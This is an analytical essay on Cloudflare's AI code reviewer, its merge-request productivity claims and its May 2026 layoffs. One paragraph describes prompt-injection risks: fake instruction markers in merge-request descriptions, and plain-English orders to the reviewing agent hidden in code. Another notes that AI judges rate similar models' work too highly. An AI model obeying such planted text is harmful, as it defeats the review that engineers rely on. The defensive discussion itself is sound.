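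In May 2026, Cloudflare also claimed that AI reviews 100% of its code. The Code Orange post says enforcement of the Codex applies "without exception to our entire codebase". This is best read as covering every repository, not every line. The reviewer looks at changes, so it may never examine old code that nobody touches, and it is designed to skip outside libraries and most generated files. "Break glass" is also a kind of exception. In April, a team had to add the reviewer to its repository's settings, so complete coverage would have required every team to do so or the company to do it for them.

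### An "uncorrelated set of eyes"

Prince argued in May 2026 that AI reviewers provide an "uncorrelated set of eyes". The idea is sound in principle, because a second reviewer is most useful when their blind spots differ from the first one's. Suppose two reviewers each miss a proportion p of all bugs, and the correlation between their misses is ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if both always miss the same bugs). The share of bugs that gets past both is then

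p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If two reviewers each miss 20% of bugs and their misses are unrelated, 4% of bugs get past both. With a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, 12% get past both. With a correlation of 1, 20% do, so the second reviewer catches no additional bugs.

Whether Prince's claim holds depends on whether the AI is checking after a human or after another AI. The bug collection in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* offers a rough test of the human case. The agent missed 20.4% of the bugs that humans found in time and 35.8% of the bugs they overlooked. If its misses were unrelated to people's, the two rates should have been the same, so bugs that are hard for people seem to be harder for AI too. But the agent still caught nearly two-thirds of the bugs that human reviewers overlooked, which makes it very useful, and Prince's argument largely holds up for code that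 people write and review.

AI review is a weaker check on code that an agent wrote. The engineers' agents run mostly on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic also do the most demanding review work. Cloudflare assigns review models by the difficulty of the job and describes no rule that the reviewer must come from a different company than the writer, so Claude presumably often reviews code that Claude wrote. If a review model is overloaded, the system switches to an older version from the same family.

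*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can replace human reviewers, but concedes that a model may overlook the kind of security hole it tends to create. Its main remedy for missed defects is to have several independent agents, possibly built on different models, review the same change and agree before it goes through. Cloudflare's seven specialists each look for different problems instead. They cover more subjects than one agent would, but a security hole might have only one agent looking for it, and the coordinator mostly judges what the specialists have already reported.

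Research on other tasks suggests that using different companies' models would help, though perhaps not much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on standard test questions and measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. The rate was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company in the largest dataset, of 349 models, and 2.2 points higher in another, of 71. It was also higher for more accurate models, even those from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a different measure, and found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. A reviewing model with that bias would rate code from similar models too highly.

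*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a more dramatic result, but it deserves less weight. It compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions and found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. But it calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If half the answers were yes, two forecasters who guessed independently at random around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, would have errors with a correlation of about 0.86. The high correlations are therefore little evidence that the models share blind spots.

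Direct tests on code are small and hard to interpret. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) had several models review 30 pieces of code, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. The paper acknowledges that this design cannot separate a reviewer's independence from its ability. If another company's model finds more bugs, it may simply be the better reviewer.

Cloudflare's coding and review agents can also make the same errors because they read the same AGENTS.md file and the same Codex, regardless of which models they use. If AGENTS.md contains an outdated instruction, the coding agent may follow it and a reviewer may approve the code for following it, though the AGENTS.md specialist exists partly to prevent this. The reviewers do start in a new session without the coding agent's reasoning, and their prompts tell them to look for faults. This makes them more independent than an agent that checks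 its own work in the same conversation, but not enough to call them "uncorrelated".

### Limits and criticism

Cloudflare lists four weaknesses in its AI reviewers. They lack the history behind a system's design, so they cannot assess whether a change takes it in the right direction. They can detect that a change alters how other programs must call a service, but can't confirm that all of those programs have been updated. They struggle to detect faults that appear only when two operations happen in a particular order. Very large changes are also expensive to review.

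The second of these is especially relevant to Cloudflare, where much depends on separate systems working together. Both 2025 outages began with a change in one place that existing code elsewhere could not handle, and a reviewer that mainly studies one merge request at a time would have difficulty spotting that kind of problem.

Cloudflare also describes a defense against manipulation, though it may be incomplete. The coordinator's instructions use markers to separate its orders from the text of the merge request. An engineer could imitate those markers in a description to insert new orders, so the system strips them out. But removing markers would not stop another attack that *The End of Code Review* warns about, in which an attacker hides ordinary English sentences addressed to the reviewing agent in the code itself.

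Programmers who discussed the system on Hacker News in late May raised other objections, the most serious of which concerned learning. Cloudflare opens its post by praising code review as a way to share knowledge, but doesn't discuss what happens to that knowledge when software does the reviewing. One commenter noted that the company had spent about $5,000 in a month on trivial reviews, and guessed that an intern could do each one for about the same 20 cents and learn something too. The cost estimate is doubtful, since another commenter allowed two to three minutes per change and arrived at about $1.60. But even if an intern costs more, a junior engineer who never reads colleagues' changes loses one of the main ways to learn a code base.

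Others objected that a language model can give different answers about the same code on different days, whereas engineers expect automatic checks to be consistent. Human reviewers are inconsistent too, but they are not usually part of the automatic tests. The objection is strongest where the AI can block a merge, and it supports Cloudflare's decision to move mechanical rules into linters.

Another commenter noted that an AI reviewer can always find more to improve, so the rounds of comments may never end. Cloudflare's rules limit this because suggestions alone do not prevent approval. Commenters also caught a mistake in the post. Cloudflare warns against seven agents using the most expensive model on a typo, but says elsewhere in the post that only the coordinator uses that model.

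### The cost after April

In October 2026, Cloudflare reported that the reviewer's cost per run had doubled before prompt caching and a better choice of models cut the bill by 68%. If the doubling started from April's average of $1.19 per review, the cost rose to about $2.38 and then fell to about $0.76. At April's volume, the monthly bill would have risen from $156,000 to about $312,000 before falling to about $100,000.

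Caching should not affect what the reviewer finds, but using cheaper models for some of the work might, so the savings are a clear gain only if the cheaper reviews still catch as many bugs.

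## Whether more merge requests mean more work done

The April report uses one measurement, the number of merge requests per week, as evidence that AI has sped up Cloudflare's engineers. According to Thakur and colleagues, the four-week average rose from about 5,600 to over 8,700, an increase of 55%. The week of 23 March 2026 reached 10,952, nearly double the level of the last quarter of 2025. They say the company had never seen such a large quarter-to-quarter increase, and call the effect on developers' speed "clear".

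The conclusion that AI increased the amount of work done assumes that the number of merge requests really rose, that AI caused the rise, and that the average merge request still represents as much useful work as before. If the number rises by 55%, a drop of about 35% in the useful work per merge request would be enough to cancel the gain (1 ÷ 1.55 ≈ 0.65).

### Two counts for the same month

Cloudflare's companion post reports 48,095 merge requests between 10 March and 9 April, or about 11,000 a week. An average week in that post therefore has about as many merge requests as the record week in the April report. If the four weeks averaged in the 8,700 figure include the record one, the other three averaged just under 8,000, even further below the companion post's average.

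The two posts probably count different things. The companion post covers every merge request the AI reviewer examined, including any that engineers later abandoned, while the weekly series may include only those they merged. If so, engineers merged about four in five, which is believable. The weekly series may also leave out merge requests from automated programs, such as those that update outside libraries. But the reviewer works only in repositories on the company's standard build system, so it should have seen fewer merge requests than the company total, not more.

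The rise is still probably real, since Cloudflare presumably counted merge requests the same way at the start and end of the weekly series. But comparing the 5,600 in one post with the 11,000 in the other would make a 55% increase look like a doubling.

### What else could have raised the count

The baseline comes from the last quarter of the year, when many people take time off. Cloudflare also had two global outages in that quarter, and companies often hold back changes after an outage. If the baseline was unusually low, some of the rise was a return to normal. Engineers also had reasons unrelated to AI to submit more changes afterward. The Code Orange reliability program was still under way, and teams were preparing products for Agents Week in April.

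New staff and interns submit merge requests too, and Cloudflare publishes only the total, not the number per engineer. But hiring can't explain most of the increase. The company's published headcounts imply that its staff has grown by at most 18% since December, and probably by much less.

The AI project may have added many merge requests. Its AGENTS.md generator opened about 3,900, but Cloudflare has not published the dates. They would account for 975 a week, almost a third of the increase, if the generator opened them all during the four weeks of the later average, but only about 80 a week if it spread them over the project's eleven months. A large batch might also explain why the week of 23 March had about 3,000 more merge requests than the weeks before and after it.

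Faster review could also have produced a temporary jump. The AI reviewer had been running for only about two weeks by 23 March. If the series counts merged changes, and engineers had a backlog waiting for a first review, the reviewer would have helped clear it. That would be a real benefit of AI, but the jump would end once the backlog was gone.

These explanations probably don't account for the whole increase. Even if all the AGENTS.md requests fell in the same four weeks and the number of people writing code had grown by 10%, each person would still be submitting about 25% more merge requests than before. It is impossible to tell how much of that came from AI without a comparison group. Cloudflare could make the comparison from its own records by checking whether each engineer's output changed when that engineer started using the tools.

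### What a merge request is worth

A merge request adds one to the count whether it corrects one typo or replaces a whole payment system. Engineers can therefore raise the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces, even if they don't intend to.

In the companion post, three in five AI reviews were in the full tier, which suggests that Cloudflare's merge requests are not mostly trivial edits. Large changes probably go through more rounds of review than small ones, though, so this share may overstate how common they are. There is also no figure from 2025 to compare it with. Cloudflare has not published how many changes it later reversed, or whether customers got more features or fewer faults.

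The count can also miss useful work. Thakur and colleagues describe how the Network Firewall team used several agents to audit one of its programs against the company's engineering standards, a job that used to take weeks by hand. An audit like that may save a lot of time without producing a merge request. Some developers have also stopped using merge requests for ordinary changes. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) describes Delta, a tool from the code editor company Zed, in which developers review and accept an agent's changes inside the conversation. The same paper cites GitHub's figure of more than 17 million pull requests a month from agents in June 2026. Counting merge requests made sense when a person typed every change, but it is becoming harder to tell whether the count overstates or understates the work done.

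### The case for a real gain

A 55% increase in merge requests in roughly one quarter is large for an organization of this size. The increase came in the months after better models arrived in late 2025, which is consistent with AI having caused it. Some of Cloudflare's work, such as Faulkner's rebuild of Next.js, would probably not exist without AI.

In May 2026, Matthew Prince reported that engineers were fixing more bugs and clearing old work. Many small bugs stay open for years only because fixing them would take an engineer away from something more important, so one would expect engineers to fix more of them when changes take less work. The additional changes are therefore probably worth less than the usual ones. Suppose a team used to finish 100 jobs worth 10 points each, and AI lets it finish another 55 worth 3 points each. The number of finished jobs rises by 55%, but their total value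 rises by only 16.5%.

Prince also spoke of people becoming "two, 10, even 100 times" more productive. He gave no measure, so this is testimony and not a result. It could well be true of single tasks. Over a whole job, the parts that AI does not speed up set a limit. If an engineer spends 40% of the week writing code and AI makes that part 100 times faster, the whole week's work goes only 1.66 times as fast:

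1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 ÷ 100) ≈ 1.66

With code writing ten times faster, the result is 1.56, hardly any different.

METR (2026), a research organization that tests AI systems, surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and founders, between February and April 2026. It asked separately about AI's effect on the speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It thought one of the seven did have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though this looked more like a gain in quantity than in value. Most of the other claims were doubtful or impossible to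 judge.

METR's own employees, who know the research on this subject, reported the smallest gains of any group. The sample was far from random, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. Even so, multiplying Cloudflare's 93% by Prince's figures gives a number with very little evidence to support it.

### Trials with and without AI

The strongest reason to distrust such estimates is a randomized trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Its 16 developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, which were randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

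The trial is too old to show what AI can do now, because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were several generations behind the models Cloudflare had in 2026. The gap of almost 40 percentage points between the developers' estimates of AI's effect on their speed and the measured effect is still relevant, because a better model doesn't make people better at judging how long they would have taken without it.

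METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment as an unreliable signal. For ten developers from the first trial, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. An 18% cut means finishing about 22% more tasks in the same hours, but both intervals include the possibility of no effect.

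The true gains were probably larger, because the experiment missed many of the cases where AI helps most. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people less reason to accept working without AI. Participants who ran several agents at once had trouble reporting how long each task took.

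*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis of the same data, estimated an overall speed-up of 6%, and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The largest estimated speed-up for any one developer was 25%. The missing tasks affect these estimates too, but all three are far below a tenfold speed-up.

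Cloudflare would now have the same difficulty. With 93% of research and development staff using the tools, few would agree to go without them, and the remaining 7% are probably too unusual to serve as a comparison. Cloudflare could still give a new model to randomly chosen teams before the others.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small test in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program for training models. They were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched the others' eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the test compares two models, it does not show how much either one adds to working without AI. The task also had a clear score, which suits AI better than most engineering does. Still, the result suggests that the tools improved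 a great deal within months of the April report, and that any estimate of their effect from early 2026 is already out of date.

### Heavy weeks and light weeks at Microsoft

Most of the recent evidence comes from companies' records instead of experiments. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) analyzes 43 weeks of data from 16,223 engineers at Microsoft, which owns Copilot and employs all three authors. The paper compares different weeks for the same engineer, so differences in skill between engineers could not affect the result. In the weeks of heaviest Copilot use, engineers completed 40.5% more merge requests than in weeks without it, for the same amount of time spent coding and browsing.

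People might use every tool more in a busy week, so Heilman and colleagues checked whether use of Microsoft's AI assistant in Word, Excel and similar programs also rose with merge requests. They found almost no relation. An engineer's Copilot use was also only weakly related to how much teammates produced that week, which makes a shared deadline an unlikely explanation. Some doubt remains because nobody assigned the weeks of heavy use at random.

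The most useful result for Cloudflare is that the gain in merge requests leveled off after moderate use of Copilot. Light use was associated with 21% more merge requests, moderate use with 39%, and heavy use with 41%. Cloudflare's millions of AI requests may therefore be a poor guide to how much more its engineers produce. However, the data end in December 2025 and exclude Copilot's command-line agent, and the gains from agents may not level off at the same point.

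### A company that tried to double its merge requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies the closest parallel to Cloudflare, an unnamed software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told several hundred engineers to double their productivity within a year, measured in merged requests per engineer per month. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools. The study covers 196,212 merge requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

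| Measure | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Merge requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a change | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Changes reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Changes reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |
| Claude Code spending per developer per month | $42 (July 2025) | $856 |

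Output per developer rose 2.09-fold, so the company met its target. To find out how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among colleagues whose use had stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate can be written as

log(merge requests) = usual level + 0.11 + 0.025 × log(1 + lines AI has written for this developer)

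where the usual level depends on the developer and the month. The 0.11 is an immediate gain of about 12% when someone starts using AI. The last term is a gain that grows with use, by about 1.7% each time the accumulated lines double. At the level of use in April 2026, the two together give 1.46 times as many merge requests.

That growing gain is less certain than the formula suggests, because developers who produce more also accumulate more AI-written lines. The average effect of adopting AI was only about 14% and 18% under two stricter methods, and neither result was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He et al. argue that these methods understate an effect that builds up over months.

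The study also shows how misleading a company total can be. Merge requests rose 3.1-fold across the company and 2.09-fold per developer, but He and colleagues attribute only a 1.46-fold increase to AI. Cloudflare has published only a company total. On a logarithmic scale, AI accounts for about a third of the growth in the study's total, and the same share of Cloudflare's 55% rise would be an increase of about 16%. Cloudflare's rise happened much faster, which left less time for hiring to inflate it, so its real gain may well be higher than 16%.

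In other respects, the results support Cloudflare. Changes got larger, even though the engineers studied had a target that rewarded splitting them. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. New features per developer roughly doubled. As far as is known, Cloudflare never set a target for merge requests, so its engineers had even less reason to inflate the count.

Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the effect could have been chance. The smaller gain in older code matches Kenton Varda's experience with the Workers Runtime, where AI saved him little time. Cloudflare's increase in merge requests may likewise come more from new products and internal tools than from the old systems that carry customers' traffic.

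Each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle, and most of the additional human reviews were approvals without a comment. The company kept up by handing review to AI, as Cloudflare did in March 2026. A count of merge requests doesn't show whether a person read the code closely, or at all.

### From code to finished software

If review or testing holds up the work, writing code faster won't deliver much more software. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) tested this with records from 718 companies that adopted AI tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but the gains only partly carried through to the companies' software output. With agents, review was the obstacle. It took longer, involved more comments, and sent more changes back for revision.

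In a study of 100,000 developers by economists at MIT and Wharton, those who adopted agents such as Claude Code wrote 741% more lines of code and opened 65% more merge requests but published only 20% more releases, according to Huxiu's *MIT与沃顿研究：AI编码智能体显著提升代码量但发布版本仅增20%* (2026). MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* summarizes the same pattern.

The economists explain this with a low elasticity of substitution, 0.25, between the code that AI helps produce and the human work that comes after it, such as review and distribution. In other words, a lot more of one makes up for very little of the other. In the standard formula for such cases, if both count equally (an assumption made here for simplicity), output is

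(½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code doubles and human work stays the same, output rises by 21%. If code increases without limit, output still rises by only 26%.

Cloudflare's 55% is close to the 65% in that study. If its merge requests led to releases at the same rate, it would have released about 17% more software. The comparison is loose, because a company that updates its services continuously does not publish releases the way an open-source project does. Cloudflare has also automated part of the review that slows others down, so the gap between its growth in merge requests and its growth in released software may be smaller. It could check by counting finished features or measuring the time from a customer's request to a working solution.

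More software is not always more useful, either. Huxiu reports that the supply of new apps grew faster from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not grow in any of the four app stores the economists examined.

### Defects after the merge

Some of the additional merge requests may exist only to repair earlier ones. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked individual lines of code in 182 open-source projects for up to 13 months. Lines written by agents were changed or removed about as often as lines written by people, but they needed corrections at a 49% higher rate. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the agents' lines and 2.7% of the human ones. People made more than half of the fixes to agents' code.

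The difference of 1.3 percentage points is too small to cancel out a large gain in speed on its own. Security may be a bigger worry for a company like Cloudflare. An automatic scanner found serious security weaknesses at a 51% higher rate per line in the agents' changes than in people's. The scanner can raise false alarms. Some of the "human" code probably had undeclared help from AI, which would make the real difference larger.

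He and colleagues found no such warning sign at their company, where the share of changes that engineers reversed stayed flat. But engineers rarely reverse changes, and they fix most bugs with a new change instead. Merge requests that fixed bugs grew 2.6-fold per developer there, faster than merge requests overall, and He and colleagues could not tell whether the bugs were old or newly introduced by AI. Prince's report of more bugs fixed has the same ambiguity, which Cloudflare could resolve by checking how old the faulty code was.

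Records from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring developers' work, look worse. They cover 22,000 developers during their organizations' periods of lowest and highest AI use. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* reports that the median time in review was more than five times as long in the period of high use, and that merges without any review rose by 31.3%. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, bugs per developer and incidents per merge request also grew several times faster than output. Other things changed between the two periods, and Faros has a commercial interest in the subject, so these figures are best taken as a warning about what to measure.

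Review seems to reduce the maintenance that agents' code needs. In Xia and Miller's data, each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of changes merged without review was associated with about 6% more maintenance of agents' code, relative to human code. Cloudflare's AI reviews should help, but Xia and Miller did not test whether AI reviews help as much as human ones.

Problems may also take longer to appear than the few months Cloudflare's chart covers. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) examined open-source projects that adopted Cursor. As Xia and Miller summarize it, the projects sped up for a while, but their code became more complex and stayed that way, which eventually slowed them down. If the same happened at Cloudflare, the first sign might be a rise in the weekly count of merge requests, because engineers would need more of them to get the same work done.

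## Whether AI use explains the job cuts

On 7 May 2026, 17 days after the April report, Cloudflare's founders told all staff by email that the company would cut more than 1,100 jobs worldwide. They promised each person a second email within the hour explaining how the change affected them. The same afternoon, Cloudflare reported that first-quarter revenue had risen 34% from a year earlier.

Prince and Zatlyn gave AI as the reason for the cuts. They wrote that the way Cloudflare works had "fundamentally changed", and that they were rethinking every process, team and role for what they called the agentic AI era. They said the cuts were "not a cost-cutting exercise" and did not reflect on the work of the people leaving.

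Cloudflare promised everyone who lost a job severance equal to full base pay until the end of 2026, nearly eight months, and support for Americans' health coverage over the same period. Shares continued to vest until 15 August, even for people who had not worked the year normally required before receiving any. Cloudflare expected the plan to cost $140 million to $150 million, with $105 million to $110 million in cash, mainly for pay and benefits, and the rest in share awards. By August it had raised the upper limit to $165 million, according to the earnings call transcript in StatementDog's *Cloudflare, Inc. (NET) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Thomas Seifert, the chief financial officer, explained that the company had put speed first, particularly outside the United States.

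Cloudflare's shares fell more than 16% after the announcements. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare shares jump 18% on revenue beat and raised full-year outlook* (2026) attributes the fall to both the cuts and a weak forecast, so the drop is a poor measure of what investors thought of either.

Press reports describe the cuts as 20% of staff, which is consistent with a headcount of 5,483 at the end of March. The cuts would be 18% of the "approximately 6,100" employees given in the April report. Cloudflare is unlikely to have hired 600 people in three weeks, so the April figure probably included contractors, interns or both.

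### The 600% rise

The founders' main evidence is that Cloudflare's use of AI had grown "by more than 600% in the last three months alone", to more than seven times its earlier level. They do not say whether they measured use in people, agent sessions, requests, tokens or dollars.

The sevenfold rise in AI use probably doesn't measure the number of people using it. Even if all 6,100 people had been using AI by May, a sevenfold rise in users would mean that only about 870 were using it in early February. That seems low for a company whose engineers had been getting shared tools since the previous spring.

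Requests and tokens are more likely units, but they can also rise without staff doing anything differently. The automated AI code reviewer had been running for only about two months by 7 May, and in April it made 27% of requests through AI Gateway. If the founders counted requests, and the reviewer still had that share in May, the rise without it would be about 410%. That is still large, but the reviewer would account for roughly a third of the headline figure.

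The April report's figures also provide a rough check, because they cover most of the same three months. If use grows sevenfold in 90 days at a steady rate, the daily average for days 41 to 70 should be about 43% higher than the average for the first 70 days. Cloudflare's published totals give nearly the same daily average for both periods, which implies no growth. The two totals may not count the same thing, so this does not refute the claim. But if requests were flat until mid-April, they would have had to grow sevenfold in the three weeks before the announcement. The 600% more likely refers to something else, such as tokens, or agent sessions outside engineering.

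The founders also give a more modest figure in the email, writing that employees "run thousands of AI agent sessions each day". For comparison, 5,000 sessions a day would be less than one per employee.

The 600% figure measures activity, whatever its unit, and Uber's experience shows that activity can be hard to link to useful results. To connect the figure to the 1,100 job cuts, Cloudflare would have to show what work those people did in February that software was doing in May.

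### Builders, sellers and measurers

The founders' email, Prince's remarks to investors and an op-ed he published two weeks later together make the argument that people throughout the company use AI, and that it makes those who build and sell the products far more productive, so they need fewer colleagues to support and measure their work. The argument also holds that if many jobs have to go, one large cut is better than several small ones.

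The op-ed, in the *Wall Street Journal*, divides staff into builders (such as engineers), sellers and "measurers". *Cloudflare posted record revenue, then cut 20% of its workforce* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Prince counted middle management, finance, legal, internal auditing and revenue recognition as measurers. "The vast majority of those we laid off last week were measurers," Prince wrote. He gave no number, but even 80% of the 1,100 people laid off would be 880, or 16% of the company. The finance, legal and audit departments are unlikely to have been large enough to lose that many people, so many of the measurers laid off were probably managers.

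The employees Cloudflare says it kept were the ones who used AI most. By mid-April, nearly all engineers had used the company's AI coding tools, but probably fewer than half of the staff outside research and development had. Some of the others may have used chat applications that the April report did not count. Still, the claim that AI is used throughout the firm is weakest for the departments that lost the most jobs, and the 93% figure is not evidence that AI had replaced anyone in them.

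The cuts also do not support the common fear that AI will replace programmers first. If Prince is right, an engineer whose output rises is worth more to the company, at least while there is plenty left to build. A company with growing sales and many planned products can use more engineering, but one with neither might use the same gain to employ fewer engineers.

Heavy AI use in engineering can explain job losses in finance only indirectly, and Prince's argument contains two possible explanations. AI may do the measuring itself, or builders and sellers who use AI may need less help from colleagues.

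#### Can AI do the measuring?

Prince argues in the op-ed that AI can now measure an organization in more objective detail than even the best employees could. This is plausible for some of the work. A program with access to every merge request, ticket and invoice can produce a weekly summary that a manager used to assemble by asking people. Cloudflare's AI reviewer also does a kind of measuring when it checks every change against company standards.

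But managers and auditors do more than collect information. A manager settles disputes and decides what a struggling employee needs, and an internal auditor has to question how a number was produced. In its AI figures from April, Cloudflare gave the same total for two different periods, which is a small example of why a company needs someone to question its numbers.

Angelo cites an Anthropic study as support for some of Prince's claims. The study found that AI is theoretically capable of most tasks in finance, legal and management jobs. But it found the same for engineers and sales representatives, so it gives no reason to cut the first group and keep the second. Theoretical capability also doesn't show that AI can do a task reliably in a listed company's accounts.

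The timing also makes it harder to explain the cuts by AI use. On the August earnings call, Prince recalled that the company's claims in May about efficiency in finance, legal, procurement and management had caused "some head scratching". He attributed the gains in large part to the Cloudflare OS workspace, but the whole staff only got access to it in May, the month of the cuts. Some departments may have used earlier versions, and the requests that Rhea's team handled by hand would have shown which chores AI could take over. Even so, the founders seem to have acted largely on what they expected AI to do in these departments, after at most a few months of experience.

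The accounts for April to June show no saving in this area yet. General and administrative expenses, which normally include finance and legal, rose from 10% to 11% of revenue over the year. In dollars, they rose by roughly half, to $76.3 million, while revenue rose 36%. These figures exclude severance. A saving could well appear later, because the quarter began five weeks before the cuts and the category covers more than salaries. Many of the managers would also have been on other departments' payrolls. Research and development expenses fell from 16% to 15% of revenue over the same year. Sales and marketing fell from 36% to 33%, partly because Cloudflare moved some network costs into another category.

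#### Do faster builders need fewer colleagues?

The other version of the argument depends on how much faster builders and sellers have become. The evidence on merge requests suggests that Cloudflare's builders did become faster, but by far less than Prince described. Prince reported in August that sales productivity had risen year on year for ten quarters in a row. That streak began in early 2024, long before the AI tools in the April report existed, so AI can't be the only cause and may not be the main one.

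A large gain could also create more work for measurers. More products need more contracts, prices and legal checks, and more customers need more invoices. Cloudflare added over 80,000 paying customers between April and June 2026, as many as it had when it went public in 2019. It is also moving some large customers to contracts in which they commit a sum and draw on it as they use different products. Such contracts make it harder to decide which quarter each dollar of revenue belongs to. That job, called revenue recognition, is one of those Prince listed among the measurers.

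Under the MIT and Wharton economists' formula, if code and the human work that follows it are weighted equally, a company that doubled its code but lost a fifth of that human work would produce about 1% less than before. The economists had review and distribution in mind, not auditing, so the result does not transfer directly. But it shows that faster builders alone are not enough to justify a smaller support staff. The support work also has to become faster or less necessary, so the argument again depends on whether AI can do it.

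### One large cut or several

The founders argue that repeated small cuts leave everyone worrying for months about who will be next, and that worried people build less. Their argument is reasonable, but it would be just as reasonable if the cuts had nothing to do with AI.

If the cuts are about AI, though, there is a good argument for making them slowly. A company that cuts 200 jobs and waits three months can find out which tasks the software handles. One that cuts 1,100 at once has to guess, while the tools are changing every few months. If it cuts too many jobs, it has to hire again after losing people who knew how things worked, and if it cuts too few, there will be another round. The founders did not promise to avoid another round, though they asked their team to do this "only once" and wrote that they did not want to repeat it "for the foreseeable future".

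Other companies' experience suggests that cutting too many jobs is a risk. ITPro's *‘Today’s actions are not a cost-cutting exercise’* (2026) mentions a May 2025 survey in which about a third of British firms had cut staff in favor of AI and later regretted it, often because they were left short of skills. AI was much weaker in early 2025, so the share may be different now. The research firm Gartner has predicted that by 2029 companies will rehire 30% of the people they lay off because of AI, at a far higher cost.

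### Other explanations

Cloudflare was one of many companies to cite AI for job cuts in 2026. Block, the payments company, cut 40% of its staff in February, and Meta cut 10% in May. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counted 49,135 American layoffs tied to AI by about the time of Prince's op-ed, nearly as many as in all of 2025. A count like this depends heavily on the reasons employers give, so it is a better measure of how often companies cite AI than of how often AI is the cause.

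Critics use the term "AI-washing" for blaming AI for job cuts that have other causes. In January 2026, the forecasting firm Oxford Economics found that companies were using AI as a convenient excuse for cuts usually caused by older problems, such as poor results or overhiring. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has also called many such layoffs AI-washing, though he has an interest in people not blaming AI for lost jobs. The investor Marc Andreessen claimed in a podcast interview that "every large company is overstaffed", many of them by 75%, and that AI now gives them a "silver bullet excuse". None of the three was discussing Cloudflare specifically, so their suspicions need to be checked against its own figures.

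Earlier hiring is a more plausible explanation for the job cuts than poor results. Cloudflare's revenue was growing by 34%, and it held $4.16 billion in cash and securities. It had 5,156 full-time employees at the end of 2025 and 5,483 employees three months later, an increase of about 6%. Five weeks after that, it cut a fifth of them. A company that grows this fast can easily accumulate layers of management, and removing them would make sense with or without AI.

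The hiring is also hard to reconcile with the official explanation. Prince and Rhea both date the large improvement in AI to the last weeks of 2025. If it made so many jobs unnecessary, hiring would probably have slowed in the first quarter. The new employees may have been mostly builders and sellers, or the founders may not have been convinced until spring that the change would last. Cloudflare could clarify this by publishing how many of the 1,100 employees it cut had been hired in the previous year, and for which jobs.

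Pressure on profits may also explain the job cuts. Cloudflare's adjusted gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing its services, fell from 77.1% to 72.8% in the year to March. Part of that drop is due to accounting. As more of the network's traffic comes from paying customers, the company counts more of the network's cost as a cost of revenue and less as marketing. But its adjusted operating margin, which this change does not affect, also slipped, from 11.7% to 11.4%.

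The cuts were large enough to raise Cloudflare's profit margin considerably. Their cash costs of $105 million to $110 million mostly cover just under eight months of pay and benefits, which implies savings of about $165 million a year, or 6% of the revenue Cloudflare then expected for 2026. Its forecast on the day of the cuts implies an adjusted operating margin of about 17% for the second half of the year. Half a year's savings would account for 5.5 percentage points of that margin, nearly all of the increase from the first quarter. The estimate is rough, and margins can rise for other reasons as sales grow, but the founders must have known that the plan would raise profits considerably.

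Cloudflare is less likely to have cut jobs to pay for its own use of AI. The rough estimate based on the code reviewer's costs is $7 million to $18 million a year for tokens, at most about a ninth of the saving. Network equipment is a much larger expense, which Seifert expected to take 14% to 15% of revenue in 2026. That would be over $400 million, but the company had many times that amount in cash.

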